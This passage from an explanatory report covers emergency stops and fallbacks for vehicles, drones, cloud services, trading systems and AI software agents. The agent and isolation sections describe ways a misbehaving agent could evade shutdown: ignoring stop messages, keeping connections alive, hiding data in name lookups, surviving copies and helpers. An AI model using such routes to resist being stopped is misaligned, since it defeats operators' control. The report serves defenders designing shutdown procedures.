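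A driver can also take over by steering with enough force, or by braking harder than the system does while holding the wheel. The force and duration required depend partly on whether the driver is looking at the road. Once the system is off, no other function may automatically keep steering the car or controlling its speed. A Tesla that turned off Autosteer but kept cruise control on would break this rule if the regulation applied to it. Emergency braking and stability control, however, must stay on, a protection that Uber's test car in Tempe lacked.

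The regulation's rules for imminent collisions are harder to defend. Its introduction states that the driver can override the system at any time, but its detailed rules let the system reduce or suppress a driver's input that it predicts would cause an imminent collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may also delay switching off until the risk of collision has passed. If the software is right, this prevents a startled driver from swerving into a lorry. But the software determines whether the risk exists, so if it brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, the driver may be unable to switch it off while it keeps detecting the obstacle, which is when a kill switch is most needed. A short fixed limit on the delay would keep most of the benefit.

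After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the system turns off, and the car must not move again without manual input. The driver can't reactivate the system until they restart the engine. These rules resemble the manual reset of an emergency stop. They matter because a car that moves again after stopping can cause further harm. In October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her as it tried to pull over.

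### Cruise: a fallback that dragged a pedestrian

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so Cruise ranked its fallbacks by how much of the car still worked. With a trivial fault, the car kept driving until the end of its shift. With a tolerable fault in a safety system, it could finish its trip under stricter limits and return to base. If its performance dropped further, it pulled over and parked. If part of the main driving software failed, a secondary system slowed the car gradually and steered it out of places such as intersections. The car stopped quickly in its lane only when the main software was lost completely. Cruise also had separate responses to collisions, ranging from pulling over to an emergency stop.

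On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise's consultants at Exponent reconstructed what followed. Times are in seconds from when the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; braking after this point can't prevent a collision |
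| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at about 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 3.8 | Its traction control reacts to the resistance of her body |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 m) further on |

Exponent concluded that the first impact may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. As for the dragging, it concluded that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating". Cruise paid for the analysis and supplied the data, but the finding about the dragging is easier to believe because it goes against the company's interest.

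None of the car's sensors or other hardware had failed. Just before the impact, the woman was lying so low that the laser sensors that tracked objects for the collision software detected only her raised leg. The leg pointed toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but the software classed this impact as less severe and directed the car to pull over to the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map marked the edge in the wrong place, so the software calculated that the car still had to move. The software had also stopped classifying her as a pedestrian, but this made no difference because it applied the same collision rules to everything that wasn't a vehicle.

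The fallback thus relied on the same faulty picture of the scene as the driving software, much as the pilots of Air France 447 had to take over with the speed readings that had just made the autopilot disconnect. A simpler check ended the dragging. It detected that one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, and the car treated this as a malfunction. The check wasn't designed to find a person under the car, but it didn't depend on the cameras, the laser sensors or the map. The car still took another three seconds to stop after the check triggered.

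People could not have intervened in time either, because the first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona received the first report of any crash, and according to notes of an internal interview, one of them saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise's board, could not interview that person, so the detail is uncertain, but it fits the timeline.

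Pulling over is normally a good idea, because a stopped car in a traffic lane endangers others. After a collision, however, moving could injure someone trapped under the car. If moving with a person there would do 100 times as much harm as needlessly staying in the lane, then by the previous section's comparison of harms, the car should move only when the chance that someone is there is below about 1%. A driving system that has lost track of what the car just hit can't be that sure, so the obvious rule is to stay put after any impact that might involve a person, until someone has looked.

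California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars three weeks after the crash, and a safety recall followed. Cruise's staff had played, or tried to play, a video of the crash for regulators without telling them that the car had dragged the woman.

### Waymo: too many cars asking for help

A rule that the car must wait for a person works only if a person answers. On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

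Waymo's cars can be left waiting for a remote worker even when nobody has switched them off. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. During a large power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up and some waited a long time for an answer. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

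Waymo told California's regulator in a filing that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, or about two per vehicle.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how such a backlog can appear suddenly. Suppose 800 cars each send a help request once every two hours on a normal day, and a remote worker needs 30 seconds to answer each one. That is about 7 requests a minute, which four people can handle, so a company with 20 on duty looks well prepared. In a blackout, each moving car sends a request every ten minutes. The 20 workers can answer 40 requests a minute, which is enough to keep only 40 × 10 = 400 cars moving. At any given time, the other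 400 are waiting, each for about ten minutes.

Doubling the staff would nearly clear the queue in this example, and so would halving the number of requests. Waymo chose to reduce the requests. It announced an update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark intersections "more decisively". This is quicker than hiring, and 7,000 successful crossings give the company some reason to trust the cars. But each omitted check removes a person's chance to catch a mistake, and Waymo did not publish how often its remote workers had answered "no", a figure that would show how much protection the update gives up.

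The explanation of the backlog also comes from Waymo. Axios notes that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, so some cars may have had trouble reaching the remote staff. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, accepted the company's general account and called the incident an "operational management failure". In his view, the cars did what designers often program them to do when they are uncertain, and the company had not planned for so many doing it at once.

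How much harm the stoppages did is disputed. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a regulatory conference in January 2026, Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. At the city's hearing in March, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood pointed to video of fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymos. Both accounts can be true, and blocking even one fire engine can do more harm than delaying many commuters. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should now demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake.

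Waymo eventually suspended its service and told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. The instruction to park was close to a kill switch for the whole fleet, and the staggered return was sensible. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street might require moving particular cars first. Software that treats each car independently can't work out which ones to move first.

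### Stopping in lane, pulling over or continuing slowly

Each of these fallbacks has failed in at least one case, and none is the safest in general. They differ most in how much of the car must still be working for the fallback to work.

| Fallback | What must still work | Main danger | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in the lane | Traffic from behind; blocked emergency vehicles | The driving software has failed completely, or the car may have hit a person |
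| Pull over | Steering, a view to the side and rear, and knowledge of where the road's edge is | Hitting someone on the way; no free space | Part of the system has failed but the car can still see reliably |
| Continue slowly | Nearly everything | The fault gets worse, or was worse than it seemed | The fault is minor, or any stop nearby would block something important |

The danger from behind depends heavily on speed. With the delay and braking from the first section's example, a driver approaching at 30 m/s must see a stopped car from 120 m away. If the car ahead is still moving at 10 m/s, only the difference of 20 m/s counts, and the distance falls to

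*d* = 20 × 1.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 30 + 33 = 63 m.

On a motorway with a bend or a crest, a car that continues slowly to the next lay-by may therefore be much safer than one that stops where it is. Regulation 157 reflects this by allowing an automated lane keeping system to exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during its minimum risk manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. The lane change normally can't begin in the first three seconds, and the system must aim not to make a car approaching from behind brake harder than 3.7 m/s². On a city street at 20 mph, the risk from behind is smaller and pedestrians are close by on both sides, so stopping in the lane is often better.

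A passenger who presses the stop button in a robotaxi knows that something is wrong but usually can't tell whether the cameras or the brakes are at fault. The car therefore has to choose the fallback, and it should base the choice on checks that don't rely on the software the passenger has just switched off. It could check wheel speeds, brake pressure and a simple contact sensor in the bumper. If those checks leave doubt about whether the car can detect its surroundings, it should stop in its lane, because that relies least on the parts that may be faulty.

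The car also has to be able to change its plan after the manoeuvre begins. If it detects a cyclist beside it or unexpected resistance at one wheel while pulling over, it needs to abandon the manoeuvre and stop.

A fleet ordered to pull over all at once may run out of places to stop, and no single car can detect the shortage. If 800 robotaxis receive the order and the streets around them have 300 free spaces, at least 500 cars must keep moving or block traffic, however well each one drives. An operator can estimate in advance how many spaces each district has at different times of day. It can also give the order to one group of cars at a time, starting with those on the routes that fire engines use.

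## Cutting the network connection

A fleet of robotaxis must be connected to a network to receive an operator's order to park. CSIRO's example of a kill switch includes disconnecting the driving system from the internet, which would also prevent it from receiving any later order. Whether disconnection stops the AI component depends on where the component runs.

### Three designs

A component that runs on the device keeps acting after its network connection is cut, because its sensors, model and actuators are on board. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) describes a US Navy unmanned helicopter that kept flying by itself for 30 minutes after a software fault cut the link to its pilots.

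A component that needs remote help keeps running until it reaches a decision it can't make alone. It may then wait for an answer that can't arrive, much as Waymo's cars waited during the San Francisco blackout.

Cutting a device's network connection stops a component hosted in a data centre from serving that device, but the component keeps serving everyone else. The device's own software then has to handle errors or missing responses. On 27 February 2026, a settings change disrupted the safety filter shared by all of Google's hosted Gemini models, and customers received more errors than usual for 1 hour 58 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026). Requests failed even though Google did not report any fault in the models themselves.

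Cutting off a single data centre may not stop a hosted component either. Google Cloud reports that nine minutes after one of its UK sites lost power in October 2026, routing systems and customers' software began to redirect work to neighbouring sites. A kill switch for a hosted model therefore has to block requests to the whole service, because routing software redirects them when a single site goes down.

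| Where the component runs | After disconnection | What else is lost |
|---|---|---|
| On the device | It keeps acting | Updates, live logs and the channel for stop commands |
| On the device, with remote help | It keeps acting until it needs an answer | The same, and the person who could have answered |
| In a data centre | It no longer serves this device | Every function of the device that relied on its answers |

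The stop channel is usually the most serious of these losses. A device can store its logs and send them later, and a missing update may not matter for a day. But an operator who disconnects a moving vehicle and then sees it heading for a crowd has no way to intervene. It is safer to send the stop command first, wait for confirmation, and then disconnect.

### How a drone handles a lost link

Drone designers have to plan for disconnection because radio links often fail. The drone and its ground station exchange heartbeats, and if these stop for a set time, the drone treats the link as lost and follows a stored procedure. *DesCert* (2022) gives one with exact times:

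1. The drone receives no heartbeat for 3 seconds.
2. It flies to a rally point chosen before takeoff, hovers there and tries for 5 seconds to reconnect.
3. If it can't, it returns to its launch point and ends the mission.
4. If the link keeps failing, the drone returns after the third strike, because the connection is too unreliable to continue.

At 15 m/s, the drone covers 45 m before it even reacts.

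The right response depends on what still works. The first two columns of the table below follow *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), and the third lists what each response needs to succeed.

| What has failed | Response | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| An outside service, temporarily | Hover | Battery power and a way to hold position |
| Communication, permanently, or an on-board part that navigation does not need | Return to base | Navigation and a clear route |
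| Navigation, typically because both position and communication are lost | Emergency landing | Control of the flight path and a free landing spot |
| The ability to continue or to land safely | Stop the engines and open a parachute | Enough height for the parachute to open |

A drone can't predict whether a lost link will recover, so in practice only a time limit separates a temporary loss from a permanent one. In *DesCert*, that limit is 5 seconds at the rally point.

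The order of the responses also reflects how much each one requires. According to *UB-ANC Drone* (2015), returning to the launch point requires a GPS fix and landing does not. If a drone loses GPS, *DesCert* has it hover for 5 seconds, fly on inertial sensors alone to the last waypoint it completed, and land there. The designers preferred that waypoint to the rally point because the drone had already received GPS there, and they did not know whether it would at the rally point.

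### When returning home is the wrong response

*A Review of the Operational Use of UAS in Public Safety* (2022) found that returning home was the only automatic response to a lost link on drones made by DJI. The drone flies back at a preset height, so before takeoff the pilot has to choose one that clears every obstacle on the way. Emergency crews also used the function to bring back drones that were working normally. Such routine use keeps the function familiar, as it does with an autopilot's disconnect button.

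The stored home position can also be wrong. If a pilot takes off before the drone has saved the new location, the drone may head for an old one, which could be several states away. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* calls the return function the most common cause of drones flying away, but its evidence is a search of online discussions, which can't show how often this happens.

Cutting the radio link to a misbehaving drone is more like ordering it to fly home than ordering it to stop. The motors may run for several more minutes, and a drone with faulty navigation may be less dangerous if it lands where it is. The drone also needs a working controller to return. In *UB-ANC Drone*, the flight controller monitors heartbeat signals from a separate control unit on the drone and carries out a stored response if they stop. The fallback therefore still works if the planning software crashes.

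Large unmanned aircraft share airspace with airliners, so air traffic controllers need to know where a disconnected aircraft will go. FAA researchers suggest giving controllers the lost-link information within 2 minutes and planning routes with no turn for at least 4 minutes after controllers receive the route. At 100 m/s, an aircraft flies 24 km in 4 minutes. An immediate turn toward home would be dangerous in busy airspace, though it might suit a small drone over a field.

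NASA has tested such routes in simulation. In the tests reported in *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, eleven simulated cargo aircraft per route flew into Fort Worth Alliance Airport, ten minutes apart, among the recorded tracks of about 4,700 real flights. The researchers counted how many recorded aircraft each simulated aircraft came too close to, and where. Because the recorded aircraft couldn't move out of the way, the counts show where controllers would have to act, not how many collisions would happen.

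Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final US rules for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, known as Part 108, were still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

### A stop message or a lease

A remote stop message can act within a fraction of a second, but only if it reaches the device. The device must also check that the message is genuine, since otherwise a stranger could stop it. If no confirmation comes back, the operator doesn't know whether the device never received the command or stopped but its reply was lost.

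*Alauda Airspeeder Mk II*, a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes a demonstration flight at Goodwood Aerodrome in England on 4 July 2019. The remote pilot lost control of the 95 kg aircraft, and its safety kill switch had no effect. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where flights arriving at Gatwick wait to land, until its battery ran out. It then fell into a field about 40 m from occupied houses. Nobody was hurt.

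With a lease, the device regularly requests renewals from the operator's server and stops by itself if one does not arrive in time, so stopping it does not require a message. The Goodwood aircraft had no such timer and flew until its battery ran out. A lease might have ended the flight much sooner, if the fault had left the lease's timer working and able to cut the motors.

Suppose a lease lasts *L* = 10 seconds and the device's clock may be wrong by up to *e* = 1 second over that time. After the last renewal, the device stops within

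*L* + *e* = 10 + 1 = 11 s.

The device should count the lease from when it requested the renewal, because counting from when the answer arrived would let a delayed answer extend the lease. "Stops" here means the device begins its fallback.

The same rule also stops a healthy device if the connection is down for too long. If the device renews its lease every 2 seconds, at least 8 seconds remain when an outage begins, or 7 if the clock runs fast. An outage shorter than 7 seconds never stops the device, and one longer than 11 seconds always does. Whether an outage between 7 and 11 seconds stops it depends on the timing.

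A longer lease therefore means fewer nuisance trips but a slower stop. The table assumes a drone that flies at 15 m/s and has 100/*t* outages a month that last longer than *t* seconds. These numbers are invented, but they reflect that long outages are rarer than short ones, though still common enough to matter.

| Lease | Latest stop after the last renewal | Distance flown by then | Nuisance trips per month |
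|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 6 s | 90 m | 20 |
| 10 s | 11 s | 165 m | 10 |
| 1 minute | 61 s | 915 m | 1.7 |
| 10 minutes | 601 s | 9 km | 0.17 |

An operator can choose the length by comparing the two costs. Let *c* be the harm of one nuisance trip and *h* the harm of each extra second that a faulty device keeps running, and suppose that the operator has to rely on the lease *s* times a month. Ignoring clock error, the monthly cost is *shL* + 100*c*/*L*, which is lowest when

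*L* = √(100*c*/*sh*).

If an extra second does 100 times the harm of a nuisance trip, and the operator needs the lease once in 100 months, then *sh* = *c* and the best lease is 10 seconds. If an extra second did four times as much harm as that, the best lease would be 5 seconds. It makes sense to use both stop messages and a lease, because the operator needs the lease only when a stop message fails, so more reliable messages allow a longer lease. The stop button must also make the server refuse renewals. Otherwise the server may keep renewing the lease of a device that never received the stop message.

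Leases also suit software agents. Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire after a set time, so that "agents don't operate in perpetuity" (IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*). A runaway agent that sends several requests a second could still send thousands before a one-hour credential expires.

If many devices renew their leases through one server, a fault there can stop them all. Something similar happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in October 2025. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that AWS uses leases to track which physical servers it can assign to customers. The status checks behind those leases depended on a database called DynamoDB. When the database failed, leases timed out for about two and a half hours, and customers could not start new virtual machines.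 heise online's *AWS Outage* notes that machines still could not start after the database was reachable again. The disruption lasted from 11:48 pm to 2:20 pm the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

### How a disable setting spreads

A large online service runs thousands of copies of the same programs, so one stop command is not enough. Engineers usually store a setting such as "feature X: off" in a database that copies it to every region. Each program reads the setting there or receives it through a distribution system, then skips the code for that feature. A program that reads its settings only at startup will not apply the change until somebody restarts it.

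Google had such a control, which it called a red button, when its cloud service failed on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's full incident report. Two weeks before the failure, Google had added new code to the program that checks whether each request has permission and is within its usage limits. The code could not handle blank fields, but no test had exposed the fault. At about 10:45 am Pacific time, a policy with blank fields entered the database and spread worldwide within seconds. The checking program crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

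| Time from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| Seconds | The faulty policy has spread worldwide |
| 2 minutes | Engineers are investigating |
| 10 minutes | They know the cause and are preparing the red button |
| About 25 minutes | The red button is ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | The rollout is complete |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The large us-central1 region, in Iowa, has recovered |

TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* gives the same times for the red button. Google had built the switch before the failure and knew the cause within 10 minutes, but it needed another 30 to turn off the faulty code everywhere. The article does not explain why the switch took about 15 minutes to prepare. For a kill switch, that preparation should be done before an emergency.

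Turning the code off did not end the outage either. In us-central1, so many copies of the checking program restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed to read. Google had to limit how fast they restarted and send some of the traffic to other databases. In a shorter notice, Google (2025) reported that most regions recovered within two hours, well after the 40 minutes the red button took.

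Engineers can prevent such a rush by making each program wait a random time before it tries again, and longer after each failure. Suppose 10,000 programs restart together and the database can answer 500 requests a second. If every program sends a request in the first second, the load is 20 times what the database can handle. Spreading the requests over a minute reduces the load to about 167 a second. Devices that renew their leases after an outage need the same precaution.

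Work that has already started may continue after the control system fails. According to Google's notice, existing streaming and rented computing resources were unaffected, although customers had trouble reaching the interfaces that manage them. A customer with a misbehaving AI program on a rented machine could have lost the usual way to stop it while it kept running. Some customers' monitoring also failed, and Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because its status page was down too.

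### An off switch that caused an outage

The internet company Cloudflare can send a setting to its whole network within seconds. On 5 December 2025, that speed helped turn a minor change into an outage (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers wanted to turn off an internal testing tool that had no effect on customers, so they used a kill switch that disables individual traffic rules. Nobody had ever used the switch on a rule that runs other rules. It correctly skipped the rule, but later code failed because it needed the result that the rule would have produced.

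The setting reached the entire network in about a minute. It affected websites that account for roughly 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles, and many returned only error messages. Engineers reversed the change after 24 minutes, and the reversal also took about a minute to spread. The switch worked as its designers intended, but other code depended on the part it turned off. Engineers can find such a fault before an emergency by switching the component off on a few servers.

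By spring 2026, Cloudflare had changed its system so that most settings now spread in stages, with automatic checks and reversal. This protects against a bad setting but delays an urgent stop. Suppose a disable setting reaches 1% of servers at once, 10% after ten minutes, 50% after twenty and all of them after thirty. The harmful component then does as much damage as if the whole fleet had run it for

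0.99 × 10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 ≈ 24 minutes.

Operators can avoid most of that delay by rehearsing the off setting in stages and keeping a fast way to apply it in an emergency. A new, unrehearsed setting is safer to apply in stages, unless the component is already doing more harm than an outage would.

Cloudflare's servers now also reject a setting they can't read and keep the last one that worked. That is sensible for ordinary changes, but if a setting meant to disable a component arrives damaged, the component stays on. If a component can do serious harm and the service can run without it, an unreadable setting should turn it off. Cloudflare does part of this with a machine learning model that identifies bots. If neither the new nor the old data for the model is usable, traffic passes without the model's assessment, so customers' websites stay online with less protection.

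The company also found that a network-wide outage could cut its engineers off from the tools they needed to fix it, because those tools ran on the same network. It built backup access to 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 staff.

### Isolating a program without shutting it down

Network isolation blocks a misbehaving program's traffic but leaves the program running. Investigators can then examine its memory, which a shutdown would erase. However, the program can still delete files on its own machine.

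Blocking new connections does not necessarily end the open ones, though people commonly assume it does. On AWS, administrators control a virtual machine's traffic with sets of rules called security groups. AWS tracks most open connections and lets them continue even after an administrator removes the rule that allowed them. A program already sending stolen files over such a connection can therefore finish sending them. AWS's incident-response guide *Source containment* warns that a new security group effectively blocks only future traffic.

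A tracked connection ends on its own only after it has been idle for a set time. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking*, the default is 350 seconds on most machines of the newest type and five days on all others. AWS advises customers to keep connections open by sending a small signal at least every five minutes, and a rogue program can do the same.

Rules work differently on other providers' services. T-Systems' *Does a Security Group Rule or a Firewall Rule Immediately Take Effect* and Huawei Cloud's *Does a New Security Group Rule or Network ACL Rule Take Effect* explain when rules take effect on their own services.

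| Provider and control | Effect of a new blocking rule on open connections |
|---|---|
| AWS security group | Tracked connections continue until they time out |
| AWS network access control list | Ends them |
| T-Systems security group | Applies to them immediately |
| T-Systems firewall | Takes effect after about 120 seconds |
| Huawei Cloud security group, inbound | Ends them if the new rules forbid them |
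| Huawei Cloud security group, outbound | They continue |

An AI program that sends data or attacks other systems usually opens the connections itself, so they are outbound. On Huawei Cloud, a new outbound rule would leave those existing connections open.

An AWS access control list is the surest choice in the table for an AWS machine, but it applies to a whole section of the network and may cut off healthy machines too. *How to isolate an EC2 instance?*, an answer on AWS's help forum, describes how to isolate a single machine. The administrator first moves it to a security group that allows all traffic, which makes its connections untracked, and then deletes the rules that allow that traffic. Untracked connections end as soon as their rule is deleted. However, this method briefly opens the machine to all traffic, and some connections may survive because AWS always tracks those that pass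 through certain equipment, including the gateways that private machines often use to reach the internet.

Security groups also don't block requests to AWS's own name service, which translates website names into network addresses. These requests can carry small amounts of hidden data, so complete isolation requires a separate filter for them.

An administrator can test the block by opening a connection from the machine before applying it and seeing whether the connection survives. One tightly restricted path should stay open so that staff can collect logs and send the program a final stop command. Isolation covers only the networks that the operator controls. Cybernews reports that CrowdStrike's product cuts an agent's access to the company's network. A copy of the agent on someone else's server would keep its connection.

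## Stopping a software agent and the actions it has started

Network isolation is only one step in stopping a software agent, because its work is usually spread over several machines. An agent consists of an AI model, a set of tools, and an ordinary program, often called a harness, that connects the two. The harness sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns a request to use a tool, such as one that searches a database or sends an email. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record, and sends the task and updated record back to the model. This loop repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or somebody stops the loop.

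The model often runs in another company's data centre, but the company using the agent doesn't need to switch the model off, because stopping the harness ends this agent's requests to it. The tools are harder to deal with, because a tool may already have passed a job to another computer, which will finish the job whether or not the agent is still running.

### Asking an agent to stop

The simplest way to stop an agent is to type "stop" into its chat window. That message becomes part of the model's input, along with the task and the rest of the record. The model will often comply, but it may treat the message as applying only to the current step. The harness may also hold the message back until a slow tool has finished. In a long task, some harnesses shorten the older parts of the record to save space, which can remove an instruction to stay stopped.

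Ending the process works regardless of the model's response, because the operating system stops running the harness, which can then no longer act on the model's output. TechTarget recommends keeping the kill switch outside the model's reasoning loop for this reason. It also claims, without evidence, that an agent that can ignore a stop command will do so. The advice is sound even if most agents obey, because an emergency control has to work when the model is behaving abnormally.

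A request to stop gives a cooperative agent a few seconds to complete a half-finished transfer and list the jobs it has started. Operating systems often ask an ordinary program to close, then wait and end it by force if it is still running. The same approach suits an agent that is merely confused. If an agent is attacking another system, the wait gives it time to do more harm, so the operator should end its process immediately.

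### The shutdown sequence

A complete shutdown has eight steps.

| Step | What the operator does | What may continue if the operator skips it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuse new tasks | Closes the agent's intake | Customers, timers and other programs keep giving the agent work |
| 2. End running processes | Stops the harness and every program it launched | The agent continues its current task |
| 3. Revoke credentials | Makes other systems reject the agent's passwords and keys | A surviving copy keeps its access |
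| 4. Isolate from the network | Blocks new and open connections | A surviving program keeps sending data |
| 5. Prevent automatic restart | Disables whatever relaunches the agent | A new copy replaces the old one |
| 6. Cancel queued work | Pauses or removes jobs that have not started | Other programs carry out the agent's old instructions |
| 7. Find copies and delegated tasks | Traces everything the agent started elsewhere | Helper agents keep working |
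| 8. Repair the changes | Restores files, reclaims payments, replaces exposed passwords | The damage remains |

Several steps can happen at once, and step 5 should take effect no later than step 2. Companies often run important programs under a supervisor, a small program that restarts them after a crash. The supervisor can treat an emergency stop as a crash, and it may start a new copy of the agent seconds after the old one ends unless the operator disables the supervisor first.

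Stopping the harness may also leave the programs it launched running, since many operating systems let a program keep running after the one that started it has stopped. It is safer to stop the whole container, a closed-off environment that holds the agent and everything it has launched on that machine.

Revoking an agent's credentials may not cut off its access immediately. Some systems check with the issuer each time an agent presents a credential, but others accept a signed token until it expires, so a copy of the agent may keep working after staff close its account.

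An example shows why the queue matters. Suppose a customer service agent starts approving refunds that the company doesn't owe. It adds 50 a minute to a queue, and a payment service pays out 30 a minute. After ten minutes the service has paid 300 refunds and another 200 are waiting. If staff end the agent's process and do nothing else, the service continues for

200/30 ≈ 6.7 minutes

and pays all 500. If they pause the queue at the same moment, the company has to reclaim only 300. Pausing is better than deleting, because some of the waiting refunds may be genuine. TechTarget describes such a pause as a "session quarantine", which suspends a queue without crashing the agent and lets staff resume it later.

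An operator who stops an agent can easily miss the tasks it delegated. If an agent starts three helper agents and each of those starts three more, stopping the original leaves 12 running. The operator can find them quickly only if each one carries an identifier for the task it came from. The identifier also makes it possible to stop the whole group with a single command.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

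Stock trading firms faced these problems well before AI agents existed, because their programs place orders faster than anyone can check them. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the US broker Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

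The program, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight had installed new code on only seven of its eight servers because a technician missed one. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders accidentally activated it. The function no longer counted the shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders. From 212 customer orders, SMARS made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

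Knight had warnings. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error, but nobody had designed those emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that had a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. On average, the unwanted positions grew by

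$6,650 million / 2,700 s ≈ $2.5 million per second,

so an automatic stop at that limit would have acted almost immediately. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, but not for SMARS.

The technology staff had no procedure for halting SMARS and no guidance on when to disconnect it, so they looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders then activated the old function on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

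Disconnecting SMARS from the exchanges would have required no diagnosis. It would have forced customers to wait or go elsewhere, and SMARS normally handled about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed stocks. But the fault was costing Knight an average of about $10 million a minute. If losses had built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. The true figure would probably have been lower, since the fault later spread to more servers. Knight paid a further $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to the market.

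### Unexecuted orders and completed trades

The EU requires trading firms to have "kill functionality". *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of its rules on algorithmic trading, requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it is connected to. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, confirmed in a 2017 answer to a question about the rule, *Kill functionality*, that firms need to be able to withdraw orders from any or all venues at once.

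The rule covers only unexecuted orders. Suppose an algorithm orders 1,000 shares and has bought 400 when someone presses the button. The firm can cancel the other 600, but it still owns the 400 and has to decide whether to sell them, perhaps at a loss. Knight's $460 million loss came largely from unwinding trades that had already executed.

A firm has to block new orders before it cancels the old ones, just as an operator should close an agent's intake before clearing its queue. Cancelling orders alone would not have saved Knight, because its orders were turning into trades at about 1,500 a second and SMARS would have replaced any that staff cancelled.

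Trading venues also have a kill switch. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, a copy of the EU rule in the UK financial regulator's handbook, lets a venue cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks and is technically unable to delete them itself. The regulation lists revoking completed trades as a separate power, for malfunctions of the venue's own systems, so a firm whose own algorithm goes wrong can't rely on it. That limit makes sense because the other party to a trade may already have resold the shares.

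The venue's switch would be worth copying for AI agents because it works even when the firm's own computers have frozen. A payment service or email provider could likewise block an agent from its side.

These switches can also be selective. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, the documentation for a commercial trading platform, describes a page where staff can cancel orders by customer, account, trader or algorithm. The page requires confirmation before it acts. An emergency stop on a machine has no such step, but here the second or two it takes is probably worthwhile, because a mistaken cancellation could remove a trader's protection, such as a waiting order to sell a falling stock at a set price.

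### What staff can undo

Other agent actions also become harder to correct once they take effect.

| Action | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stock order | Cancel it | Make the opposite trade, possibly at a loss |
| Payment | Remove it from the queue | Ask for the money back |
| Email | Delete it from the outbox | Send a correction |
| Deletion of a file | Stop the job | Restore a backup, if there is one |
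| Publication of a password | Block the post | Replace the password and check who has used it |
| Copying of private data | Block the transfer | Ask for deletion, with no way to be sure of it |

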